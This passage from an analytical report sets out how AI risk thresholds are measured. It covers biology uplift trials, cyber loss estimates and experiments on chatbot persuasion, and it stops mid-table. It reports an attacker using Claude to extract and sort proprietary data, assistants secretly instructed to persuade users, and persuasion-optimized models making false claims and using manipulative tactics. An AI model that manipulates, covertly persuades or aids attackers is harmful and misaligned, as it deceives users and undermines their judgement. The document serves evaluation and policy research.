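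One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill acquired only at the bench. Another is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. By the original coding, 56 people in the model group got past an important planning step in one task, but only 12 finished the task (21 per cent). The reanalysis found that only 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory, which makes the success rate at the bench as high as 41 per cent. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the other participants, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do now. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that relying on lab inexperience is a poor security strategy, because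 the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational skills.

Two developers have tested planning rather than laboratory work. Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders scored the internet group at 25 per cent and the group with Claude Opus 4 at 63 per cent. This 2.53-fold uplift was below the 2.8 threshold Anthropic had set, and every participant made critical errors. Amazon's researchers set every scenario at 100 or more casualties and asked experts to judge how likely each plan was to cause them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

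Estimating deaths from these results would require a baseline number of expected deaths, which nobody has. For the core laboratory sequence, Hong and colleagues estimated a pooled ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If the chance of a successful attack changed by the same ratio, which is a generous assumption, a hypothetical baseline of 100 expected deaths a year would become 132, with a range of 69 to 235.

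### Safeguards before proof

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4, even though the result of the planning trial was below its threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached the company's threshold for help to novices, while stating that it had no definitive evidence. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own threshold.

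Anthropic was more definite by September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the expert level.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, after an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a demanding research task with the model. In the biological scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had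 not made clear what higher number would have changed it.

### The weight of rare extremes

Critics can fairly object that ranking risks by deaths can place an event that has never happened above losses that occur every year. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and Aum's biological programme apparently killed none, so a forecaster who relied on the record would rank biology low. Biology ranks high because of the estimated toll of an unprecedented attack, which is the least certain number in the calculation. Forecasters could not detect a large error in that estimate from ordinary incidents.

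The defence is that deaths on this scale are severe and irreversible. A bank can repay stolen money and a company can restore its files from a backup, but nobody can bring back the people a pandemic kills. Anthropic adds that robust defences against biological weapons are hard to build and that an attack might come without early warning. If the first event could be catastrophic, waiting for a record of past harm could mean waiting until many people have died.

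That is a convincing reason to test for biological risks early and to add safeguards before the evidence is complete. It is less helpful for deciding how much testing is enough, since no practical set of tests could exclude a chance as small as 1 in 70,000. The focus on extreme events also comes partly from where the threshold is set, rather than from counting deaths. A developer that used the state laws' threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured would have to take attacks on the scale of the Tokyo subway attack seriously, including chemical ones, while a threshold based on COVID-19 would exclude them. Irreversibility is also not unique to deaths, since a small group's control of a state may be just as hard to undo.

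## Cyber attacks and the count of dollars

Victims of cyber attacks can put a dollar figure on much of what they lose. A company that is attacked gets bills from investigators, lawyers and equipment suppliers, claims on its insurance and often reports the cost to shareholders. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion, a sum that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats as a lower bound. Reported cyber insurance claims rose by roughly 40 per cent that year, according to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026). The same paper notes that researchers have widely studied the financial cost of attacks, particularly for insurers, but that estimates of their likelihood remain largely qualitative.

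A single cyber attack can be very expensive because many machines run the same software. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, study malware that copies itself between machines and encrypts, wipes or corrupts their data. The hardest part to build is what they call an "elite exploit", which is code that breaks into widely used software without relying on a user's mistake and gives the attacker a high level of control. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked such exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which were plausibly the most costly cyber attacks ever.

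Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both could have been worse, since WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Worst-case versions might have cost around $100 billion.

### Three attacks and the property test

Published loss figures for cyber attacks usually include more than the "damage to, or loss of, property" that California's SB 53 counts. Three large attacks show how much this difference would matter if a frontier model had materially contributed to each.

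NotPetya is the strongest candidate for passing the monetary threshold. The data it destroyed plausibly counts as property, and just over a tenth of the estimated damage would be enough to pass. The damage came from one outbreak of one piece of malware, so a court could easily treat it as a single incident.

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processes billions of American insurance claims a year. ABC News' *UnitedHealth has a strong second quarter, but cyberattack keeps it cautious* reports that hackers got into its system in February 2024 and used ransomware to encrypt and freeze large parts of it. The attack cost UnitedHealth $3.09 billion that year, including $2.2 billion in direct response costs and $867 million in business disruption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. The attack would pass the threshold if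 a court counted a little under half of the response costs as spending on repairing damaged property. UnitedHealth also lent $9 billion to affected healthcare providers, who had repaid about half. The loans are not losses, but they suggest a strain on providers that UnitedHealth's costs don't include.

The August 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover would probably fail the test. It stopped production for weeks and disrupted more than 5,000 organisations. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which grades British cyber incidents by severity, estimated the loss at £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion; Wells, 2025), or about $2.5 billion at $1.30 to the pound. Most of it was lost manufacturing output, according to BusinessCloud, so all other losses came to less than $1.25 billion. The centre's total also includes incident response and interruptions at suppliers, according to Infosecurity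 Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*, so rebuilding computer systems accounts for only part of that remainder.

| Attack | Published loss | Part closest to property damage | More than $1 billion in property damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Destroyed data and systems | Probably |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.09 billion | Some of the $2.2 billion in response costs | Depends on how a court treats restoration |
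| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About $2.5 billion | Rebuilding of computer systems | Probably not |

All three would still have to match one of the routes listed in the law, and attacks that people direct closely match none of them. NotPetya spread without supervision, but the law's test is whether the frontier model itself acted unsupervised, and a worm that a model helped write is a separate program.

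OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, has looser wording and refers to "$1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident. If "losses" means any financial loss, the Jaguar Land Rover attack would meet that threshold. The framework also covers models that enable people to carry out large attacks, so OpenAI assesses cyber risks that the Californian definition leaves out.

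### A baseline of $500 billion

Most cybercrime is far smaller than these attacks, and its total cost is much less certain. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, reviewed 27 sources. Existing estimates ran from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions, and some came from security vendors who gain publicity from large numbers. The researchers built their own estimate from three parts:

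- **Individuals, about $200 billion.** In a 2020 survey of some 10,000 American adults, losses from six kinds of crime averaged $49 a person. The researchers adjusted this for inflation and for crimes the survey had not covered, then scaled it to the United States and the world.
- **Businesses, about $200 billion.** In a British government survey, 43 per cent of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. Of those, 16 per cent reported a bad outcome, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That works out at $726 for every business surveyed, which the researchers tripled to allow for other incidents before scaling it to the public sector and the world.
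- **Defence, about $100 billion.** This is half of what the world spends on cybersecurity, on the assumption that the other half pays for responding to incidents.

The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Small choices in the method change it a lot. The tripling is a judgement between two extremes. If the worst incident was the only costly one, business losses would be about $60 billion, and if all of the roughly 20 attacks a year were equally bad, they would be about $1.2 trillion. For individuals, the published formula uses the six surveyed crimes' share of cybercrime complaints in 2019, which was about 30 per cent. By 2024 that share was only 14 per cent, and using it would raise individual losses to about $440 billion.

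The estimate includes fraud as well as hacking, but it leaves out revenue lost when a business cannot operate. Most of the Jaguar Land Rover loss would therefore not count.

Against this baseline, an AI-driven increase of 0.2 per cent would add $1 billion a year, and an increase of 20 per cent would add $100 billion. Nobody could observe the smaller increase, because the uncertainty in the baseline is 900 times as large. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that even estimates made after the fact will need several kinds of evidence, such as traces of AI-written code in malware and changes in hiring by fraud operations.

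### How a model adds $68 billion

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, it estimates the expected harm from extra attempts if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For example, the baseline has 80 million phishing attempts a year. The model would add 20 per cent, or 16 million, of which 12 per cent would succeed and cause $10,000 in losses each, for a total of $19.2 billion.

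| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
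| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| New exploits against hardened targets | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $180 million |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |
| National-scale compromise | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $2 million |
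| **Total** | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

The first four rows are common crimes that need little skill, and they make up 73 per cent of the total. Only the last two rows average more than $1 billion per success. Together, those two rows add about $10 million to the total, and their figures imply one additional success roughly every 380 years.

The annual total is therefore 68 times SB 53's monetary threshold, but the calculation implies almost no added chance of a single event that would meet it. No court would treat 1.9 million account takeovers by unconnected criminals as one incident. The paper acknowledges this and uses $1 billion only as a reference point for annual harm. The EU's Code of Practice may be broader. It lists "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" as a risk, which Lukosiute and colleagues argue could include a general rise in smaller attacks.

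### Guesses, and the missing defenders

The $500 billion is the only dollar figure in the calculation with an outside source. The paper sets the baseline figures for all ten kinds of attack so that they add up to it, and describes the dominance of common crime as a modelling choice. The figures for the largest attacks look wrong. They assume about seven successful attacks a year that average $3 billion or more, including more than one a year at $10 billion, even without AI. Halstead and Righetti's history includes only one worm on that scale, NotPetya.

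The numbers of extra attempts are also guesses, as are most of the success rates. Only the 60 per cent rate for large firms comes from a test, which used a simulated company network. Multiplying the chances of completing each stage of such an attack instead gives 8.4 per cent, which would cut the added harm to large firms from $18 billion to $2.5 billion. The paper does not resolve this conflict. The estimate for a model that never completed the simulated attack would still be $49.9 billion, so the main test result affects only about a quarter of the total.

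Other choices make the total too low. The calculation applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attempts. If the 80 million existing phishing attempts also succeeded 12 per cent of the time instead of 10, they would add another $16 billion.

The total also depends on who can use the model. The authors assume that publishing its weights, so that anyone could copy and modify it, would double the harm to $136 billion, and that restricting it to vetted customers would cut the harm to $0.32 billion. They have no measurements to support either adjustment. The conclusion that unrestricted public access adds well over $1 billion a year is firmer, because it would hold even if the baseline were only $100 billion.

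The $67.9 billion is a gross figure because it assumes that defensive AI has no benefits. A model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them. Lukosiute and colleagues believe defensive AI is most mature against common crime, though they have not measured this. If it cancelled half of the added harm from common crime, the total would fall to $43 billion, and if it cancelled all of it, to $18 billion. Neither adjustment includes any reduction in existing crime, and a 14 per cent cut in that $500 billion would offset the entire increase. Lukosiute and colleagues accept that the net effect of AI could be positive, though they expect small firms, health systems and poorer countries to benefit less.

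The $10 million figure for single catastrophes is also open to dispute. Halstead and Righetti asked small groups of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters (17 to 21 people per round) about a future in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. Their risk model implies that this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm alone. That is 100 to 1,000 times the $10 million figure, partly because in the scenario anyone can download the model without safeguards. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 also roughly tripled in this scenario.

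The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look conservative. Software worms are therefore a more plausible route to a billion-dollar incident than the paper's table implies. There is much less precedent for attacks on power grids causing damage on that scale. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack on the US grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is four orders of magnitude beyond any grid cyber attack so far.

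### What the invoices leave out

Ransomware kills people, but none of the totals above includes these deaths. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They compared attacked hospitals with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later, rather than with hospitals that were never attacked. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Looking only at these patients matters because attacked hospitals divert ambulances, which changes who arrives later.

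In absolute terms, about four in 100 hospitalised Medicare patients died during an attack instead of the usual three. SecureWorld (2024) reported an earlier estimate from the same research of 42 to 67 deaths between 2016 and 2021, not counting patients outside Medicare. Ransomware therefore killed at least eight times as many people as the anthrax letters. The upper estimate exceeds 50, but the deaths came from many separate attacks, so they would not meet the casualty threshold. Putting a dollar value on the deaths would not change much either, because at the $20 million per casualty that the state laws imply, 67 deaths come to $1.3 billion over six years, compared with $500 billion a year.

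Espionage is harder to price. A spy who copies a design leaves the original in place, and the victim may never learn what was taken or how a rival will use it. Lukosiute and colleagues exclude stolen intellectual property for this reason. They also cite a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which an attacker used Claude to search databases, extract proprietary information and sort it by its intelligence value. A dollar estimate of the harm from such a campaign would include little beyond the cost of the clean-up.

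Some intrusions weaken a country before they cause any damage. In the Volt Typhoon campaign, hackers backed by the Chinese state kept access to American critical infrastructure for up to five years before anyone discovered them. They may have gained the ability to disrupt essential services in a war, but until they use it there is no incident and almost no financial loss. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware attacks on its government. Repair costs capture little of the harm to a state that loses the use of its own systems. Lukosiute and colleagues think the harms they could not quantify, including those to national security and public trust, may well exceed the direct costs they estimated. If so, the counted share of harm from cybercrime could be below half.

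### Same law, same tests, different thresholds

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic treated cyber risk differently even though they faced the same monetary threshold, which suggests that units alone don't determine testing priorities. OpenAI's policy included a formal capability threshold for cyber attacks. Anthropic had written in an earlier policy that advanced cyber capabilities could pose serious risks but that the right threshold was unclear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, from February 2026.

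Both companies' models nevertheless went through demanding cyber tests. One was a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per attempt. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* collects the results:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
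| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Newer models have since been released, and these scores would probably have been higher with more tokens, because performance had not levelled off at 100 million. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found that Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges.

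OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having reached its "High" threshold, added safeguards, started a trusted-access programme and published the results. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack and, in the paper's assessment, met OpenAI's definition of High, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. The practical difference was smaller than this suggests, as Anthropic had not publicly released any version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards, Halstead and Righetti noted in July. The paper, also from July, still listed no cyber threshold for Anthropic.

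OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* now sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers. The second covers models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the third covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. Neither tier includes a dollar threshold. OpenAI's separate definition of severe harm does, and on its lowest reading that threshold is $200 billion. The worst-case worm would cause $100 billion in damage, and cybercrime as a whole would have to rise by 40 per cent to add $200 billion a year. Unless OpenAI expects mass deaths or an attack much worse than NotPetya, its dollar figure does not explain why it tracks cyber attacks.

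Ease of testing may explain more. A simulated network gives a clear result after each run and needs no volunteers, whereas the eight-week laboratory trial with biology novices ended without a clear answer.

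## Experiments on how far AI changes people's minds

Persuasion is easier to test than laboratory skill because an experiment needs only a website and perhaps half an hour of each volunteer's time. Researchers have run such experiments on thousands of people, and their estimates are far more precise than any available for biology.

### From a conversation to a number

Researchers ask each participant how strongly they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign participants to chat with a model that argues for the statement or to join a control group, which might chat about something neutral. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. If the average rises from 40 to 52 in the first group and from 40 to 42 in the control group, the persuasion effect is 10 points.

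That average could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in ten swung from total disagreement to total agreement. Other researchers report the change in the share of people who support a policy, or use standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. The choice of measure can change how large a result looks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one conversation about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The conversation moved opinion by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 per cent of the scale's length. On one of the three questions behind that figure, the share of supporters shifted by 21 percentage points.

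Besides the immediate shift in opinion, some studies measure persistence, which is the share of the effect that remains weeks or months later. Some also measure behavioural outcomes, which are things participants do, such as signing a petition, rather than opinions they report. Others include a human comparison group, in which people try to persuade the same kind of participants. Like the internet-only group in the biology trials, this group lets researchers estimate uplift, which they cannot do by comparing the AI with a neutral chat.

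### Candidates, policies and adverts

In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters during three national elections. They recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and randomly assigned each one a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

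The size of the effect depends on the topic as well as the country. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the same team found effects of 10 points or more when it tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effect was much smaller for Trump and Harris, which may be because Americans had probably heard most of the arguments about them already.

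Even 3.9 points is about four times the effect of the traditional adverts that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, though that compares different people in different experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) directly compared chatbots with a campaign video as part of two experiments with 19,145 participants. The video raised support for letting immigrants without legal status pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four models raised it by an average of 20.3. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), which tested an older model, found no significant difference between chatbots and campaign videos. Neither comparison held time constant, since the videos lasted a minute or less and a typical conversation ran to several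 exchanges.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, examined what makes AI persuasive. It collected 76,977 responses from British adults who each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, shifted opinion by 11.8 points.

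Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade best, and used it to choose the replies of a small open model that can run on a laptop. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched an earlier version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on a developer's largest models would therefore not stop a determined group from building a persuasive model of its own.

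Tailoring arguments to the individual, a common worry about AI, added only 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear benefit from either customised messages or interaction. In the British study, however, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The advantage of conversation may depend on how researchers set up the exchange.

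Facts, or claims that looked like facts, mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The instruction to supply information worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Lin's team found that stopping a chatbot from using facts made it far less persuasive. But when Chen and colleagues reused the information instruction, it slightly helped three models and cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

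### The cost in accuracy

The more persuasive models made more false claims. Across the British experiments, fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 per cent under other instructions to 62 per cent under the information instruction. The researchers estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who began by disagreeing, but that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

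The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author on both the British and the election studies, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

In all three countries, Lin's chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. An influence operation can therefore spread false claims without instructing a chatbot to make them.

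### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Over four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or a model. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers in each skilled group could win £1,000.

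| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

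For a campaign that could hire canvassers instead, the uplift from AI is 5.9 points per conversation, less than half of AI's total effect of nearly 13. That figure doesn't account for cost or the number of conversations. A model can hold thousands of conversations at once, far more than a canvasser can hold in a day, so much of AI's uplift could come from having more conversations rather than more persuasive ones.

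Coached debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap between them and the AI but didn't close it. In normal use, the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

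Across the groups, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, since whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the persuader's share of false claims.

The contest suited AI in some ways. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so the humans could not use prepared answers as a campaign's texting team might. They also tested only typed conversations between strangers, and a friend, a doctor or a canvasser on the doorstep might be more persuasive.

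### Signing and giving

Opinions are easy to change if nobody has to act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the next.

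The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying information was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight methods tested. The most effective method, which combined the other seven, raised it by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the signatures came mainly from people who already did. An evaluation that measures only opinions could therefore miss a model's ability to mobilise existing supporters, which may matter more for a protest or an election than changing minds.

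The result was similar for donations. In the last of the contests with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Neither outcome required much of participants, and neither study shows that AI could make people do something expensive or dangerous.

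### Whether a model tries and whether it succeeds

Google DeepMind, which has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, distinguishes efficacy, how far a model changes what people believe or do, from propensity, how often it uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. The other studies mostly combine the two. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They think even a failed attempt does some harm, because it treats the person's judgement as an obstacle.

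Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal. It was instructed to use manipulative tactics in one condition and not to deceive in another. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. Another model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt.

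The manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of responses when the instructions called for them and in 8.8 per cent when they did not. On policy questions, the two versions were about equally effective, and both were more effective than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, and attacks on an out-group with more. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt only when a conversation is already going badly. Even so, counting manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people.

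Results on one subject did not predict results on another. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were written as focus-group reviews. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to act on policy and health topics, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Because these comparisons pool the conditions, they may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign or donate.

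Akbulut and colleagues report efficacy as odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after a conversation with the odds after reading the cards, so their results cannot be put on the same scale as the point shifts in the other studies. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

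### True and false persuasion score alike

These experiments usually produce a number of percentage points per person exposed. Evaluators can obtain this number reliably, but like a score on a simulated cyber attack, it measures capability rather than harm. A chatbot could score 10 points by talking people out of a false belief about vaccines or by talking them into it. It could also score 10 points with arguments people are glad to have heard or with tactics they would resent if they understood them. Google DeepMind's efficacy measure has the same limitation, because it counts every change of mind in the intended direction, however the model achieved it.

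In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that people were not inherently less susceptible to a misleading AI than to an informative one. If true claims had a strong natural advantage, separating good persuasion from bad would be less urgent. Debunking did produce large changes of belief more often than promoting conspiracies did, and later corrections reversed the effect of the conspiracy arguments. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes the evidence on whether AI is equally good at instilling true and false beliefs as limited.

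A developer could add a fact-checking score, but accuracy alone would not determine whether persuasion is harmful. Rand points out that an argument made of true claims can mislead by what it omits. The scores also don't show who chose the goal, how many people heard only one side, or what happened because people changed their minds.

### Paid attention and ordinary use

The main criticism of these experiments is that researchers pay people to sit through a political argument. In ordinary life, most people would ignore the message, leave the conversation or never start it. They would also hear opposing arguments.

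Follow-up surveys partly address this criticism, because the effects should vanish quickly if participants were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained in the British study, and about a third remained in the election study. The longest follow-up was in the contest with human experts, where 2,782 people answered again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 3.3, so one conversation can still have a small effect months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

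The best evidence on forced exposure comes from the eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the test began. They then secretly instructed some users' assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could arise naturally. Other users had an ordinary assistant for all eight weeks, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

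The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a basic income of $1,500 a month. The gap is tenfold partly because many users never saw the argument. The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings.

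Low exposure explains only part of the difference. The instructions raised the share of people who received an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of them had responded as strongly as people did to the open conversation, the average effect would have been about 0.18, five times what the researchers found. The covert arguments were also weak. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and users whose conversations offered more openings for the argument did not change their minds more.

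Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which telling participants that a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive.

These findings are a strong reason not to multiply a laboratory effect by the number of people who use chatbots. A survey experiment estimates the effect of a persuasive conversation, but researchers still have to estimate how often such conversations happen. Even the field experiment probably created more opportunities for persuasion than normal use would, because the researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in about 0.51 per cent of American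 conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

However, the experiment covers only one way of using AI to persuade. The researchers gave the models restrained instructions and did not train them to be more persuasive. They tested a single policy and expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. They did not test a companion chatbot that someone has trusted for years, or a political campaign that texts voters and raises the subject itself.

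## Measuring influence operations outside the laboratory

Outside an experiment, nobody randomly assigns people to see propaganda, and researchers rarely have a record of who saw it. They usually discover an influence operation when it is already running, and they don't know what its operators want. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian company that ran fake American social media accounts, organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters faced about 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) uses the case to show that an outsider can't tell whether the operators were pleased with the turnout or disappointed by the lack of violence.

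Researchers therefore measure what they can observe. The table starts with the measure furthest from actual harm and ends with the closest.

| Measure | Data needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
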